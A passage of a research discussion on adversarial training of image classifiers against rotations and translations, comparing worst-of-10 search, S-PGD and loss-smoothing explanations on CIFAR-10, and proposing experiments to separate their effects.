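L(φ₀) + 1.5 · |dL/dθ| + 0.15 · (|dL/dδu| + |dL/dδv|).

Training on these images therefore lowers the loss at random settings and reduces its slopes there. If the loss changes by 0.2 per degree, that slope adds 0.3 to the training loss. Worst-of-10 training lowers the highest loss among ten scattered settings but does not directly reduce the slopes.

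The small gradient steps clearly have a large effect. With ALP on CIFAR-10, a random draw alone gave 71.49%, and adding five gradient steps raised this to 77.80%. These experiments don't test whether flatter slopes explain the gain. One test would replace the gradient steps with a worst-of-10 search within the same small neighbourhood. If the resulting networks were equally good, the benefit would come from searching close to a random point rather than from the gradient itself.

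Training on varied, moderately hard images might also work better than training on the hardest ones. The small gains from doubling the number of draws and from learning the order of Hsiung and colleagues' composite attack fit this idea. However, worst-of-10 did better than S-PGD without a penalty, so harder images sometimes help. One could test the idea directly by training on the image with the third- or fifth-highest loss among ten random draws, which would keep the variety and change only the difficulty.

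Training may also smooth the loss, which would make a gradient search work better as training goes on. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss of a few selected images against each of the five colour and rotation parameters. The curves were smoother, flatter and lower after composite training than after standard or pixel training. This is evidence that training changes the loss landscape, but only for those images.

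Smoothing did not make S-PGD a reliable attack on Yang and colleagues' networks. Even on a CIFAR-10 network trained with ALP on both original and transformed images, S-PGD reduced accuracy by only 13% as much as the grid did, not much more than the 9% on the network trained without a penalty. Even if the loss became smoother, a five-step search still missed most of the remaining errors.

Adding parameters might also smooth the loss. For training, Sun and colleagues built an inner search that adjusts a flow field and the six affine parameters together. Their CIFAR-10 plots show a much more regular loss surface than Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. This fits the conjecture that gradient search struggles when it has too few directions. But the plots are slices through a space of more than 2,000 parameters, and a smooth slice does not show that the search finds the most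 harmful rotations.

For pixel attacks, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the inner search with a penalty on the network's response along a fixed set of directions, which avoids computing a new input gradient at every search step. A similar penalty for rotations and shifts would need only three directions, one for the angle and one for each shift. Comparing this penalty with S-PGD would show how much of S-PGD's training value comes from reducing the slopes.
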